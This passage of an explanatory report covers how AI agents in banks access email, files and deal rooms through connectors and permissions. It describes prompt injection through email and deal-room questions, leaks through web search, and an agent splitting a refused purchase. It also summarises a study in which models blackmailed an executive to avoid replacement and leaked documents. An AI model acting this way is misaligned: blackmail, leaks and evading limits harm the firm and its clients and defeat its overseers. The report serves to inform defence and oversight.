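# AI agents in finance and business with access to email, deal rooms and order placement

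## What these agents are and how they are given authority to act

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out by calling other software. Banks, brokers and ordinary companies use agents to search email, prepare documents, check payment instructions and, in some cases, place trades. The model inside an agent may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. An agent adds tools the model can call, credentials for using them, and rules about which actions need a person's approval.

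### The working loop

A language model without tools can only produce text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how the model suggests steps and the user carries them out one at a time, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email, while the model infers whatever information it cannot access.

An AI agent acts by calling tools. Suppose an analyst at a bank asks an agent to compare a borrower's latest accounts with last year's and send the credit team a summary. The agent's software gives the model this task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The model first outputs a request to call one of them, such as a document search. The software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the next tool call, and the process repeats to open each year's accounts, write the message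 and send it. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call, or when a person or a preset limit stops it.

Here the model chose the steps to reach the goal the analyst had set. If the search also turned up a confidential memo about the borrower's merger talks, the agent may well have read it, and the analyst had neither asked it to nor told it not to.

### How a request becomes an action

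A connector is software that links an agent to a mail system, a document store or a brokerage. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. The application running the agent contains what MCP calls a "client", and the service it connects to runs a "server".

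Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tool use, describes how a model uses a tool. The client requests a list of the server's tools, and the model selects one from it. The client then sends the server the tool's name and the arguments the model supplied. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

An agent gets permission to act through an access token, a digital pass that the client attaches to its requests. Model Context Protocol (2026) has an authorisation server issue these tokens, consulting the user where necessary. The client then acts on behalf of the "resource owner", the person or firm whose data is being accessed. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or sending it. The server may choose to list only the tools that those scopes allow, so that an agent with a read-only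 token never sees a "send" tool. Scopes limit what the agent can access, but not what it does with the data afterwards.

Microsoft documents the chain more fully for Foundry, its service for building and running agents. When an agent calls a tool under its own identity, four things happen:

1. Foundry proves to Entra, Microsoft's identity directory, that it may act for this class of agent.
2. Entra issues a token that identifies the particular agent.
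3. Foundry exchanges that token for another, which is valid only for one destination, such as a storage account.
4. The destination checks the token, looks up the roles an administrator has assigned to the agent, and grants or refuses the request.

The main reason to put limits in the fourth step is that the model takes no part in it. Even if a misleading document changes the requests the model generates, it cannot change which roles the agent holds.

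The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the inputs before sending them. It mandates no particular interface. The July 2026 version makes confirmation easier to build. According to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can now answer a call by requesting something further, such as a confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Whether anyone sees a prompt before an order goes out still depends on the firms that build the application and the connector.

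When a call fails because a date is in the wrong format or a value is out of range, the specification advises clients to return the error to the model so that it can adjust its input and retry. It puts "business logic errors" in the same class. This is useful for a mistyped date but less obviously so for a purchase over the spending limit. The model receives the refusal in the same form as a typing mistake, and an agent might respond by splitting the purchase in two.

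### Three patterns of access

An agent needs credentials to act. Microsoft's guidance for Agent 365, a product for managing agents in the workplace, distinguishes three patterns for whose credentials the agent uses, each with a different lifetime.

| Pattern | Whose permissions apply | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for a user (delegated access) | The user's, within what the user has consented to | For the request |
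| Acting as an application | The application's own, which an administrator grants | No stated period; the permissions granted define it |
| Acting under its own user identity | The agent's own account, plus whatever people share with it | Persistent, and it accumulates |

Delegated access is the easiest to reason about. The token carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions, and the agent can reach nothing that the user could not. Microsoft recommends this pattern for data that belongs to users, such as email and files. An agent acting for a senior banker could still reach a mailbox and shared folders that may hold years of confidential transactions.

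An agent acting as an application has no signed-in user. Microsoft's example is a background agent that summarises system events overnight. No user's permissions limit what such an agent can access, so its access depends on how narrowly the administrator sets it. Microsoft Entra does block agents from holding certain high-risk permissions, including full control of all user accounts.

The last pattern treats the agent as something like a colleague. Microsoft describes a type of user account for agents, which can have a mailbox, chat access and membership of staff groups, and can inherit those groups' permissions. The account has no password, cannot hold privileged administrator roles and lasts until an administrator deletes it. BNY, a large US custody bank, runs agents that fit this pattern, though the underlying technology may differ. In InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents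 from research aids into digital coworkers* (2026), BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, describes a digital employee nicknamed Payment Pete, which has a login, works in the bank's systems and has a human manager who checks its quality. Such agents need not have wide access. In mid-2025, BNY's agents had no broad view of companywide information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

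This pattern differs from the others because the agent accumulates information over time, as Microsoft acknowledges in its Agent 365 guidance. Any user can forward an email to such an agent or upload a file, and the agent may later use that material in a reply to somebody else. Without guardrails, anyone who can talk to the agent may receive answers that reflect its full access, including content they have no right to see. The information available to the agent can grow without an administrator changing any settings.

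In Entra, agents of one kind share a template called a "blueprint". Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that the blueprint holds the credentials while the individual identities hold the permissions. An attacker who steals one blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to use every agent made from it.

### Four grades of permission

In its guidance on access controls, Microsoft advises developers to separate an agent's actions by their consequences. Reading customer data should require the user's authorisation. Drafting needs no approval as long as it has no effect outside the system. Sending, submitting, deleting and updating should require policy checks and often explicit approval. In finance, it makes sense to treat actions that commit money as a separate grade, which gives four grades: read, draft, send or file, and commit money.

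At the Swiss bank UBS, agents use read access to collect information from meetings, accounts and email. They generate thousands of alerts a day for financial advisers, for instance that a client's annuity is about to mature. Agents with read access can pick up information they should not later use, a risk that is easy to overlook because reading sends nothing outside the bank.

When an agent drafts something, a person can still discard it. PYMNTS reported that one BNY agent finds weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them and then requests approval from a human manager. A suite of agents that Anthropic launched in May 2026 is closer to deal work, with tasks that include pitchbooks (presentations bankers use to seek business) and credit memos.

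At the next grade, agents send messages to people outside the team or file documents in an official record. A firm can correct a message after sending it but may not be able to recall it. Microsoft's own Sales Development Agent replies to customers, and Microsoft filters the material it can use to keep unrelated or sensitive deal data out of its replies. Morgan Stanley planned in July 2026 to begin testing assistants that deal with its wealth-management clients at any hour.

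The highest grade of authority is over money, which covers securities orders, purchase orders and payments. Richard James, head of AI product at UBS, says the bank's agents can execute trades and transfer funds once an adviser approves the transaction. The broker Robinhood offers retail customers a version of this through accounts for agents.

An agent can hold a different grade of authority in each system, and the combination matters more than the highest grade. An agent that reads only public prices and places orders is a fairly ordinary trading program. If it can also read a banker's inbox, any order it places may have been influenced by what it read there.

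### Access and authority

An agent's access is what its credentials let it do, while its authority is what the firm or the customer has approved. The two often differ for human staff. For example, an accounts clerk may be able to see the whole payroll but have permission to look at only one department. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argued in September 2026 that companies should draw the same distinction for agents and back written instructions with technical safeguards such as permissions and approval gates.

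The model takes in an instruction such as "do not email clients without approval" as text alongside everything else, and it may fail to follow it. If the agent has no permission to send email, that failure does no harm. Microsoft's guidance applies the same idea to a tool that drafts email, which gets no permission to send until the user approves. The tool's access then matches its authority at each moment, and a check outside the model enforces this.

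An agent can have access to a bank account and the customer's authority to use it, but lack the bank's. In October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large US banks were restricting outside agents that had entered customer accounts, in some cases with passwords the customers had supplied. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the customer has agreed to the agent's entry, but the bank's terms may require customers to log in themselves. If the agent then moves money in a way the customer never wanted, the bank may not be able to class the transaction as unauthorised, because the customer handed over the credentials, according to Reuters reporting in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. The claims that agents acted independently of their users come from unnamed sources, and Axios did not establish that anyone lost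 money. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

Morgan Stanley blocks third-party agents from its platforms, but in June 2026 it announced that corporate clients' agents could connect to its stock-plan administration systems and pull data through MCP. The bank evidently objects to how some agents get access rather than to all outside agents. An agent that uses the bank's own connector has permissions the bank has set, whereas one that logs in with a customer's password looks to the bank like the customer.

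### Some terms from finance

The limits on an agent's authority in a bank often come from rules about information. For example, a bank may be advising a company on a secret plan to buy a listed rival for well above its market price. Until the companies announce the plan, it is inside information, because it is not public and would matter to an investor deciding whether to buy or sell. US law calls this material nonpublic information, or MNPI.

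The rival's advisers put its contracts, accounts and litigation files into a deal room, or virtual data room, an online store of documents for the transaction. Only people working on the deal can get in, and often each group sees only part of it. Inside the bank, an information barrier separates the deal team from colleagues who trade shares or publish research. The barrier combines rules about who may speak to whom with technical limits on folders, mailboxes and chat. The compliance department may also put the rival on the restricted list, a list of securities for which the bank bars or limits trading or research.

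The information barrier controls who has access to confidential information, while the restricted list limits what the firm can do. Both were developed for people, who work on one side of the barrier or the other. An agent that serves both the deal team and the research desk doesn't clearly belong on either side. Microsoft's software can apply information barriers to agents with their own identities, as it does to staff, but somebody at the bank still has to decide where each agent belongs.

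### How common such agents are

The broadest recent figures come from the consultancy McKinsey's survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent reported scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent. The survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants at all levels of seniority, including 595 from the larger organisations and 1,035 from the smaller ones. It defined agents as systems based on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that "act in the real world" and can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on their own.

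That definition is close to the one given at the start, so the figures are relevant here. However, they rely on employees' and executives' reports about their own organisations, and McKinsey advises companies on AI. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which are far removed from trading. The questions also covered business functions rather than permissions, so the 40 percent figure doesn't show how many of these agents are allowed to send an email or make a payment.

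The evidence for banks is thinner. A June 2026 KPMG survey put the share of banks piloting agents at 51 percent, but InvestmentNews, which relayed the figure, gave no sample size or definition. In November 2026, Reuters reported that all the major US banks deploy agentic AI, in businesses that include wealth management, payments and transactions, and that several are placing new limits on their own agents (published in Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*). The report is a journalists' summary with no count of agents or of the transactions they handle, so it supports the claim that every large US bank has some agents at work but gives little indication of how much they do.

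Suppliers report much larger numbers, but these count software downloads. The MCP project claimed in July 2026 that its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, and calls MCP the industry standard. The downloads show that developers are building with the protocol. But automated systems download the same package again each time they rebuild a program, and the totals don't distinguish kits used in weather tools from those used in payments systems.

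Accounts from people in the industry suggest that most agents in banks still work at the lower grades of authority. Bhavi Mehta, who leads advanced analytics for financial services at the consultancy Bain, said in July 2026 that banks were using agents mainly for internal purposes and keeping a person involved in any critical function. Koren Maranca, Morgan Stanley's head of AI for wealth management, said the bank's agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. Agents at UBS do execute trades, but only after an adviser approves each transaction.

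## Access to email, calendars and shared files

Agents in banks do much of their reading and drafting in email. A banker's mailbox holds offers, draft contracts and client complaints, and few of the messages are labelled by project. Anyone who knows the address can send messages to it. An agent with access to the mailbox therefore handles material of very mixed sensitivity, some of it written by strangers.

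### What the products may do

Claude for Outlook is an add-in that puts Anthropic's model in a pane beside the user's mail. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* listed it as "coming soon". A beta followed within the month, and by early December the add-in was generally available on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic names private equity and investment banking associates among its intended users. The add-in sorts unread mail into messages that need the user, messages Claude can handle and unimportant mail to archive. It also summarises threads, reads Word and Excel attachments, compares calendars to propose meeting times, and writes replies into Outlook's compose window. The user has to send each reply, because the add-in does not request Mail.Send, the Microsoft permission for sending mail.

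The add-in's limits on reading are looser. It asks for approval before it searches the mailbox by keyword or date, or lists more than 25 emails in one step. But a request can take several steps, so Claude can read more than 25 emails in total without asking, and the user can turn off the approval prompt for searches.

Anthropic's separate connector for Microsoft 365 can send email if an administrator has enabled its "write tools". According to Anthropic's *Connect to Microsoft 365*, the default is for Claude to ask the user to confirm each email it sends or forwards and each calendar change. In "Automatically approve" mode, these actions can run without a prompt unless an automated check flags them as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions.

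Until 9 November 2026, users on company plans generally had to approve every email the connector sent. Since then, administrators have been able to set the sending tool to "Always allow", which lets each user turn off the approval prompt. A user's earlier choice of "Always allow" may then take effect immediately. Anthropic also scheduled a change for 9 December or later that would turn on write tools previously blocked by default, with approval required, unless an administrator had blocked them. A bank that never made a decision about sending email could therefore end up with the tool enabled, although it would still need to have consented to Microsoft's Mail.Send permission.

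Microsoft's products range from simple commands to agents that work for weeks. Copilot in Outlook flags, archives, moves and deletes messages when the user types an instruction, and it updates the mailbox automatically. Copilot Cowork handles longer tasks across mail, calendar and files. It shows the user a draft and asks for approval before sending an email, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. The user can choose "Don't ask again" to skip the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. In the version Microsoft documented in April 2026, the user can also approve all waiting actions at once with an "Approve All" button.

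Autopilot, which Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026 for a first group of US customers, works without a prompt for each task. It monitors chat channels, follows up on email and continues work on a project over days or weeks. During setup, it reads the past 30 days of mail, meetings, chats and files that its user can access, but sends nothing, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」 仕組みと利用条件は？* (2026). Mynavi News describes asking the user before important actions as optional, so a firm would need to find out how Autopilot handles outgoing mail when the option is off.

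Microsoft's agents with their own user accounts have their own email address, file storage and a place in the organisation chart, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity*. A new agent's mailbox is usually ready within 15 minutes of an administrator assigning the licence. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, but agents that take part in team workflows under their own access were still in public preview at that date. The platform does not generally require a person to approve the mail these agents send, so whoever builds the agent decides whether individual messages need approval. Administrators can restrict whether an agent exchanges mail with outsiders, and Microsoft's guidance for Exchange Online, its mail service, advises them to do so.

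OpenAI and Google took a similar approach to approval in 2025. At its launch in July, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked permission before consequential actions and required the user to watch while it sent email. Google's Gemini Agent, introduced in November, asked for confirmation before sending messages. OpenAI now also has a product called Dots. TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l’agente che lavora senza prompt* describes the Autopilot demonstration as similar to Dots but built around work.

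| Product | Can it send email? | Does sending need approval by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Outlook | No | The user always presses Send |
| Claude's Microsoft 365 connector | Yes, once write tools are on | Yes, outside "Automatically approve" mode |
| Copilot Cowork | Yes | Yes |
| Autopilot | It follows up on email | Users can require confirmation; default unclear |
| Microsoft agents with their own mailbox | Yes | No platform-wide rule |
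| ChatGPT agent (at launch, July 2025) | Yes | Yes, with the user watching |
| Gemini Agent (at launch, November 2025) | Yes | Yes |

### One request, from search to sent reply

Suppose an associate at an investment bank is using Claude with the Microsoft 365 connector. She asks it to find the other side's last email about the deadline and reply agreeing to another week.

Two administrators have already acted. The owner of the bank's Claude account enabled the connector, and an Entra administrator consented to the permissions it requests. The associate then signed in with her Microsoft account, and Entra applied the bank's sign-in policies. From there, Anthropic's security guide for the connector allows the request to be followed step by step:

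1. **Search.** The model requests the email search tool. The connector exchanges the associate's token for one that works with Microsoft Graph, the interface to her mail and files. Microsoft checks that the token carries the Mail.Read permission and that she has access to the mailbox. Search is not among the actions for which Anthropic promises a confirmation prompt.
2. **Reading.** The matching messages enter the model's input. No permission check decides which of them the task requires.
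3. **Drafting.** The model writes a reply, and the connector saves it as a draft, which needs the Mail.ReadWrite permission.
4. **Sending.** The bank's setting for the sending tool must allow it, the associate confirms, and Microsoft checks for Mail.Send. The connector also caps the number of messages and recipients per user, and it rejects attachments.
5. **Delivery.** The message goes out from the associate's address with a header identifying it as agent-initiated. Teams messages sent through the connector carry no such mark.

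Some of the bank's usual checks work differently with the connector because, after sign-in, requests come from Anthropic's servers. In Anthropic's testing, Entra evaluated these requests based on the device the user had when she connected, even if she had since switched to another. A policy that admits only traffic from the bank's own network blocks the connector for everyone unless the bank exempts Anthropic's addresses.

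Microsoft's checks cover the associate's rights and the type of action, but not whether the recipient is entitled to know what the reply contains. If the search also returned her own side's notes on how far the client would go on price, and the model included a figure from them in the reply, the reply would still pass every permission check. The disclosure would be noticed only when the associate confirms the reply, and only if she reads the draft with that possibility in mind.

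### Files a user could open but never would

File permissions in a large company tend to be looser than anyone intended, a problem usually called oversharing. For example, a team shares a folder with the whole firm to meet a deadline and leaves it open afterwards. This may do little harm for years, because nobody outside the team knows that the folder exists. An agent that searches everything its user can open removes that protection.

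An analyst preparing to pitch for a manufacturer's business might ask an agent for everything the bank has on the company. If another team has left a paper about a planned takeover of that manufacturer in a folder open to all staff, the agent may return that too. The analyst would then know something he should not, even though he asked an ordinary question and the agent stayed within his permissions. The agent may also have already put the information in the pitch.

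A firm using Claude's connector can't prevent this by limiting the agent to a few safe sites. The connector searches everything the user can reach in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and Anthropic doesn't support permissions for individual sites because the underlying search covers the whole organisation. An administrator can revoke SharePoint access entirely, but that removes much of the reason for having the agent. Otherwise the firm has to correct the permissions on the files themselves, which is slow when it has decades of files.

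Sharing a conversation can spread the material further. If the analyst shares his chat with a colleague, she can't see the documents the connector retrieved, but she can see Claude's answer, including any information from them. The file permissions that would have kept her out of the folder don't apply to the answer.

Firms also use sensitivity labels. An employee or an automatic rule marks an email "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy then stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Software outside the model enforces this limit, but that software failed in early 2026.

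Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that carried a confidential label, even where a policy should have excluded them. Microsoft's advisory CW1226324 attributed the fault to a coding error affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* dates the advisory to 3 February 2026 and the first customer reports to 21 January. WFMD instead gives 21 January as the day the fault began, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* gives it as the day the fault was identified. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices did not disclose when the defect was introduced, so it may well be older than the first reports. The notices also did not include the number of customers or emails affected. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

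The harm was probably narrower than some headlines suggested. In a statement published by WFMD, Microsoft described the affected emails as ones the user had written, stored in the user's own drafts and sent folders, so Copilot would have been summarising people's own messages back to them. But a sent reply often quotes the messages it answers, so the summaries could presumably draw on other people's words too, as TechRadar noted. Firms that relied on labels also had no assurance during those weeks that the labels were working. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reported that Microsoft had built these controls so that companies could keep AI away from sensitive material.

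Claude for Outlook handles an uncertain label more cautiously. According to Anthropic, if a firm has chosen to block certain labels, the add-in won't work on a received email when it can't check the label. This will annoy users when the check fails for an unrelated reason, but it is the safer default for a bank. It would not help if a coding error meant that the software read the label correctly and processed the email anyway.

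### Agents that accumulate what people share

Oversharing concerns the permissions of the person making the request. Agents with their own identity accumulate access, so they can cause problems even if every file permission is correct.

Suppose a bank gives its healthcare team an agent with a mailbox. A director forwards a client's draft results to the agent so that it can update a spreadsheet. Two weeks later, a junior colleague who isn't on that client's deal asks the agent how the sector's margins are developing, and its answer reflects the draft results. An access check on either person's actions would have found nothing wrong, because the director was allowed to share the file with the agent and the colleague was allowed to ask the question.

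Group conversations add to the difficulty. To answer safely, the agent would need to share only what the least privileged participant is allowed to know, and to work that out again whenever somebody joins.

How well this works depends on who made the agent. Microsoft says its own agents "attempt to enforce access checks at runtime", meaning when they compose an answer. For other companies' agents, it supplies labels and policy signals but doesn't control how the agent behaves. If an outside agent lacks the required controls, the IT department can block it. Microsoft also advises new users to start with public or non-sensitive material, which is sensible but excludes most of what a deal team would want an agent for.

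Autopilot combines both sources of the problem. It starts by reading a month of its user's mail and files, and colleagues can then mention it in a Teams channel and ask it for information, as Mynavi News describes. TecnoAndroid relays Microsoft's assurance that the underlying technology respects existing permissions, but the risk depends on whose permissions those are. If the agent answers a colleague using everything its user can see, the colleague in effect gains the user's access. If it first checks each source against the colleague's own rights, the risk is much smaller, although the agent's memory could still contain a conclusion drawn from a restricted file after the file itself has been filtered out.

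A simpler precaution is to give separate teams separate agents and delete each one when its project ends. This stops the accumulation, but teams lose some of the convenience of an agent that remembers everything. In Microsoft's system, deleting an agent also deletes its user account.

### Instructions hidden in incoming mail

A language model takes in everything as text, so it has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's instructions from instructions a stranger has written into an email. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the stranger gains some control over an agent with the user's permissions. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

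Email is particularly exposed to prompt injection because an attacker can send a message without access to the firm's systems. The injected instructions may be in the body, the signature or an attachment, and may be invisible to a human reader. An agent that can only read and summarise might give its user a false account of a thread, while one with more tools might disclose documents, alter a draft or hide a message the user needed to see.

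In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have used it to send an email that caused Copilot to reveal internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

Anthropic found related weaknesses when it tested its own add-in. In May 2026, its *Use Claude for Outlook* reported "edge scenarios" in which somebody could manipulate the beta version into passing on sensitive information, through web searches containing the data or through access to files. They could also make it draft replies or take inbox actions that the user never intended, and archive, move or flag messages if the user had let it act without review. The models available then were Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, all far newer than those in the best-known experiments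 on email agents. Anthropic gave no success rates, so these findings show that the failures were possible but not how often a real attacker would achieve them.

Web searches can bypass the protection that approval offers. A search query is an outgoing message, so if the model puts a confidential figure in one, the figure leaves the firm even while the draft reply is unsent. Users might reasonably overlook this because Claude for Outlook can't send email. A firm that wants to control what leaves has to control every tool that contacts the outside world, including those that people think of as read-only.

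Microsoft's network controls, available for some kinds of agent since May 2026, address part of this by allowing connections only to approved web destinations. For agents with their own mailboxes, the limits on external mail help with both incoming and outgoing messages. Outsiders cannot write directly to an agent that accepts mail only from colleagues, although a colleague can still forward it a stranger's message.

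Human review is the last safeguard in most of these products, and Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* makes users responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf. Reviewers can catch a wrong recipient or a strange request in the preview, but they are less able to notice that a plausible paragraph took its wording from an email they never opened. Options such as "Approve All" and "Don't ask again" make them even less likely to notice, because these options are most tempting on busy days, when people read least carefully. Anthropic advises against using its add-in on mailboxes with privileged or regulated data "without appropriate organizational controls". Most mailboxes on a deal team contain such data, so a bank needs those controls before it can use the add-in.

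### The simulated mailbox in "Agentic Misalignment"

An agent might also misuse what it reads without outside interference. The best-known experiment on this is *Agentic Misalignment* by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, which Anthropic published in June 2025. They placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies, where the models could read internal email and send messages without approval.

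In the main scenario, the model managed email for a fictional firm and had the goal of advancing American competitiveness. Emails in the mailbox showed that the firm was changing direction and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails showed that the executive was having an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model threatened to expose him in order to stop the replacement.

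Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Nobody had told the models to do this, and some wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical before going ahead.

In a second scenario, closer to a bank's concerns, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched its own. The researchers varied whether the company's direction conflicted with the model's goal and whether the model faced replacement. The models refused to leak when neither condition was present, but either one could be enough to make some models do so. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the misconduct but did not eliminate it.

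The scenario can be criticised as contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this criticism. They had removed the milder options, so the model had to either fail at its goal or cause harm. The affair and the replacement plan also appeared close together in a short set of emails, whereas in a real mailbox they would have been scattered among thousands of others. A model might have treated the affair as a cue in a story and written what would be expected to come next. The researchers knew of no case of such behaviour in real use.

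The researchers also tried to find out whether the models had recognized the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious test, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. What a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its output, and the researchers did not assign those beliefs at random.

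The percentages come from testing 2025 models in a scenario designed to elicit this behavior, so they don't measure the chance that an office agent will act against its employer. The access that the experiment assumed is more informative. The agent could read personal messages unrelated to its work and send email that no one reviewed. An agent with its own mailbox and no approval step would have sent the threat, whereas Claude for Outlook would have left it in a compose window until someone pressed Send.

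## Access to deal rooms and confidential transaction documents

The seller's advisers choose every document in a deal room and decide who may open it before the first bidder logs in, whereas a mailbox receives whatever people send to it. An agent faces much finer permissions in a deal room than in email. Most of the difficulties arise after the agent has taken information out of the deal room.

### How a deal room controls people

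Suppose a family is selling a packaging company and has three bidders. Each bidder signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which limits who may see the company's documents and what they may use them for. The bidders can then begin due diligence, in which they inspect the company's contracts, accounts and disputes before a purchase.

An administrator, often at the seller's bank, puts each bidder's staff and lawyers into a separate group. The groups can't see each other, and a bidder may not know who its rivals are. The administrator then sets each group's rights to each folder or document. A group might be allowed to read the customer contracts on screen but not print or download them, and have no access to the payroll. The seller's team can also redact names and prices. Intralinks' *Securing the entire deal lifecycle with DealCentre AI* lists redaction alongside watermarks, which help to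 trace a leaked copy. Shoobx, another provider, has a "diligence mode" that tracks what an outside party does in the room and watermarks whatever it downloads.

Bidders ask questions through a formal channel. A coordinator on the seller's side finds somebody who can answer, checks the reply and releases it to one bidder or to all of them. If a bidder competes with the company, only a "clean team" may see details such as current prices. In October 2025, Intralinks began letting coordinators add any member of a buyer group to a clean team, with the option of making that member's access read-only. Some Intralinks rooms also separate "public" from "private" users. The distinction is common in lending, where some investors decline inside information so that they can keep trading.

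When a bidder drops out, the administrator removes its group or lets its access expire. The confidentiality agreement usually stays in force and commonly requires the bidder to return or destroy the documents it kept.

### The Intralinks connector

SS&C Intralinks provides deal rooms under the name DealCentre AI, and its connector gives Claude and other outside tools access to them. Anthropic announced the connector in May 2026 and listed its functions as document search, diligence questions and answers, and tracking of deal activity.

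The second function could mean that the agent answers its user's questions from the documents, or that it works in the formal question channel. Intralinks' *DealCentre Connect Secure Gateway* (2026) suggests the first, since it describes users asking diligence questions in ordinary language, although the agent can also read past exchanges in the channel. Deal activity presumably includes records of who opened which documents, since Intralinks' *Put your AI tools to work in DealCentre AI™* lists analyzing "buyer intent and engagement" as a use for AI. Those records would help the seller's bank, but a bidder who saw them would learn how interested its rivals were.

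The connector uses delegated access. According to Intralinks' *Unlocking Secure AI in Dealmaking*, the server checks every request against the user's existing permissions, including the separation of buyer groups and the confidentiality of questions, before it returns anything. It also logs the user, the AI application, the time and the action.

Intralinks describes the connector as reading, searching and analysing, and mentions no function that would change a room. But it doesn't promise that the connector is read-only, so a bank should check which tools the server offers before assuming that it is. Early access was limited. Intralinks' 2026 fact sheet lists the gateway as in "Controlled Availability".

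An outside agent can also pass a question to Link, Intralinks' own AI, and receive a finished analysis instead of the documents. Intralinks promotes this as a way to save tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Less raw deal text may also reach the outside model, but the user then depends on Link having read the documents correctly.

### Datasite and other providers

Datasite's connector lets AI agents make changes in a deal room as well as read its contents. Datasite launched it on 28 April 2026 for Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Blueflame AI, an AI company that Datasite bought in 2025 (Datasite, 2026). Anthropic's *Datasite* lists 19 tools. Judging by their names, eight only retrieve information and eleven make changes, such as inviting users, altering permissions, managing roles, uploading content and managing bidders' questions. Datasite's *The data room you trust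 + the AI you love* includes a sample request for the agent to set up a whole room with a standard set of folders.

Datasite also uses delegated access, so a bidder's associate with view-only rights gains no control over the room by using an agent. The risk is on the seller's side, where an agent using an administrator's credentials could give a rival bidder access to the pricing folder. Revoking that access an hour later would not help if the bidder had already read the prices. The same agent may also read bidders' questions, and a prompt injection in one of them could cause it to change who can see which documents. None of the providers reports this happening, but a seller can avoid it by using one agent to draft answers and a different agent, or a person, to manage access.

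One of the eleven tools accepts disclaimers, which are notices a person has to accept before entering the deal room and which often restate the confidentiality terms. Datasite enforces them whichever AI tool a visitor uses. But if an agent can accept a disclaimer on its user's behalf, the seller can be less sure that anyone read it.

Some firms use Egnyte, a document store, for internal data rooms. Anthropic describes the Egnyte connector mainly as a search tool, though Anthropic's *Using Egnyte for data room management with Claude* also mentions document management. AlphaSense, a research platform, mirrors the folders in an Intralinks room and applies the room's document permissions. All of these tools can change after a firm approves them, and Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools outside developers make available.

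### Anthropic's finance agent templates

The agents that use these connectors often start from a template. Each of the ten finance templates Anthropic launched in May 2026 combines skills (written instructions for a task), data connectors, and subagents (additional models that handle parts of the task). Five cover research and client work: pitchbooks, meeting preparation, earnings reviews, financial models and market research. The other five check valuations, reconcile ledgers, close the monthly books, audit statements and screen new clients.

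None of the ten is a dedicated diligence agent. Separate packages for investment banking and private equity contain diligence skills for checklists, data packs and investment committee memos.

A firm can run a template in Claude Cowork, a desktop application that works with the analyst's own files, or as a Managed Agent on Anthropic's servers. The managed version can work through a deal closing that takes several hours. It has permissions for each tool, protected storage for credentials and a log of every tool call.

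Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026) states that the templates draft work for a professional to review and do not execute transactions, post to a ledger or make investment recommendations. This describes the templates as supplied, but they are mostly text files, and Anthropic encourages firms to edit the instructions and swap the connectors. The description no longer applies if a firm adds an order-placement tool.

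The packaging also does little to separate a bank's departments, because the investment banking and equity research packages share one central set of connectors, including Egnyte. The credentials behind each connector determine whether a research analyst's agent can reach a deal team's documents, so the bank has to enforce the information barrier through those credentials.

### From a diligence question to a memo

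An associate at one of the bidders uses Claude with the Datasite connector to find out which customers could leave if the packaging company is sold. The first four steps follow Datasite's *AI in dealmaking demands a new standard for security* (2026), and the last two use Anthropic's skills.

1. Before she asks anything, Datasite converts each document into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and stores them encrypted. Redacted passages stay out of the index.
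2. The agent requests a search for contracts that a customer can end on a change of control. Datasite checks the associate's permissions and compares the query with that project's vectors only. A clause about "transfer of a majority of the shares" can match even though the words differ.
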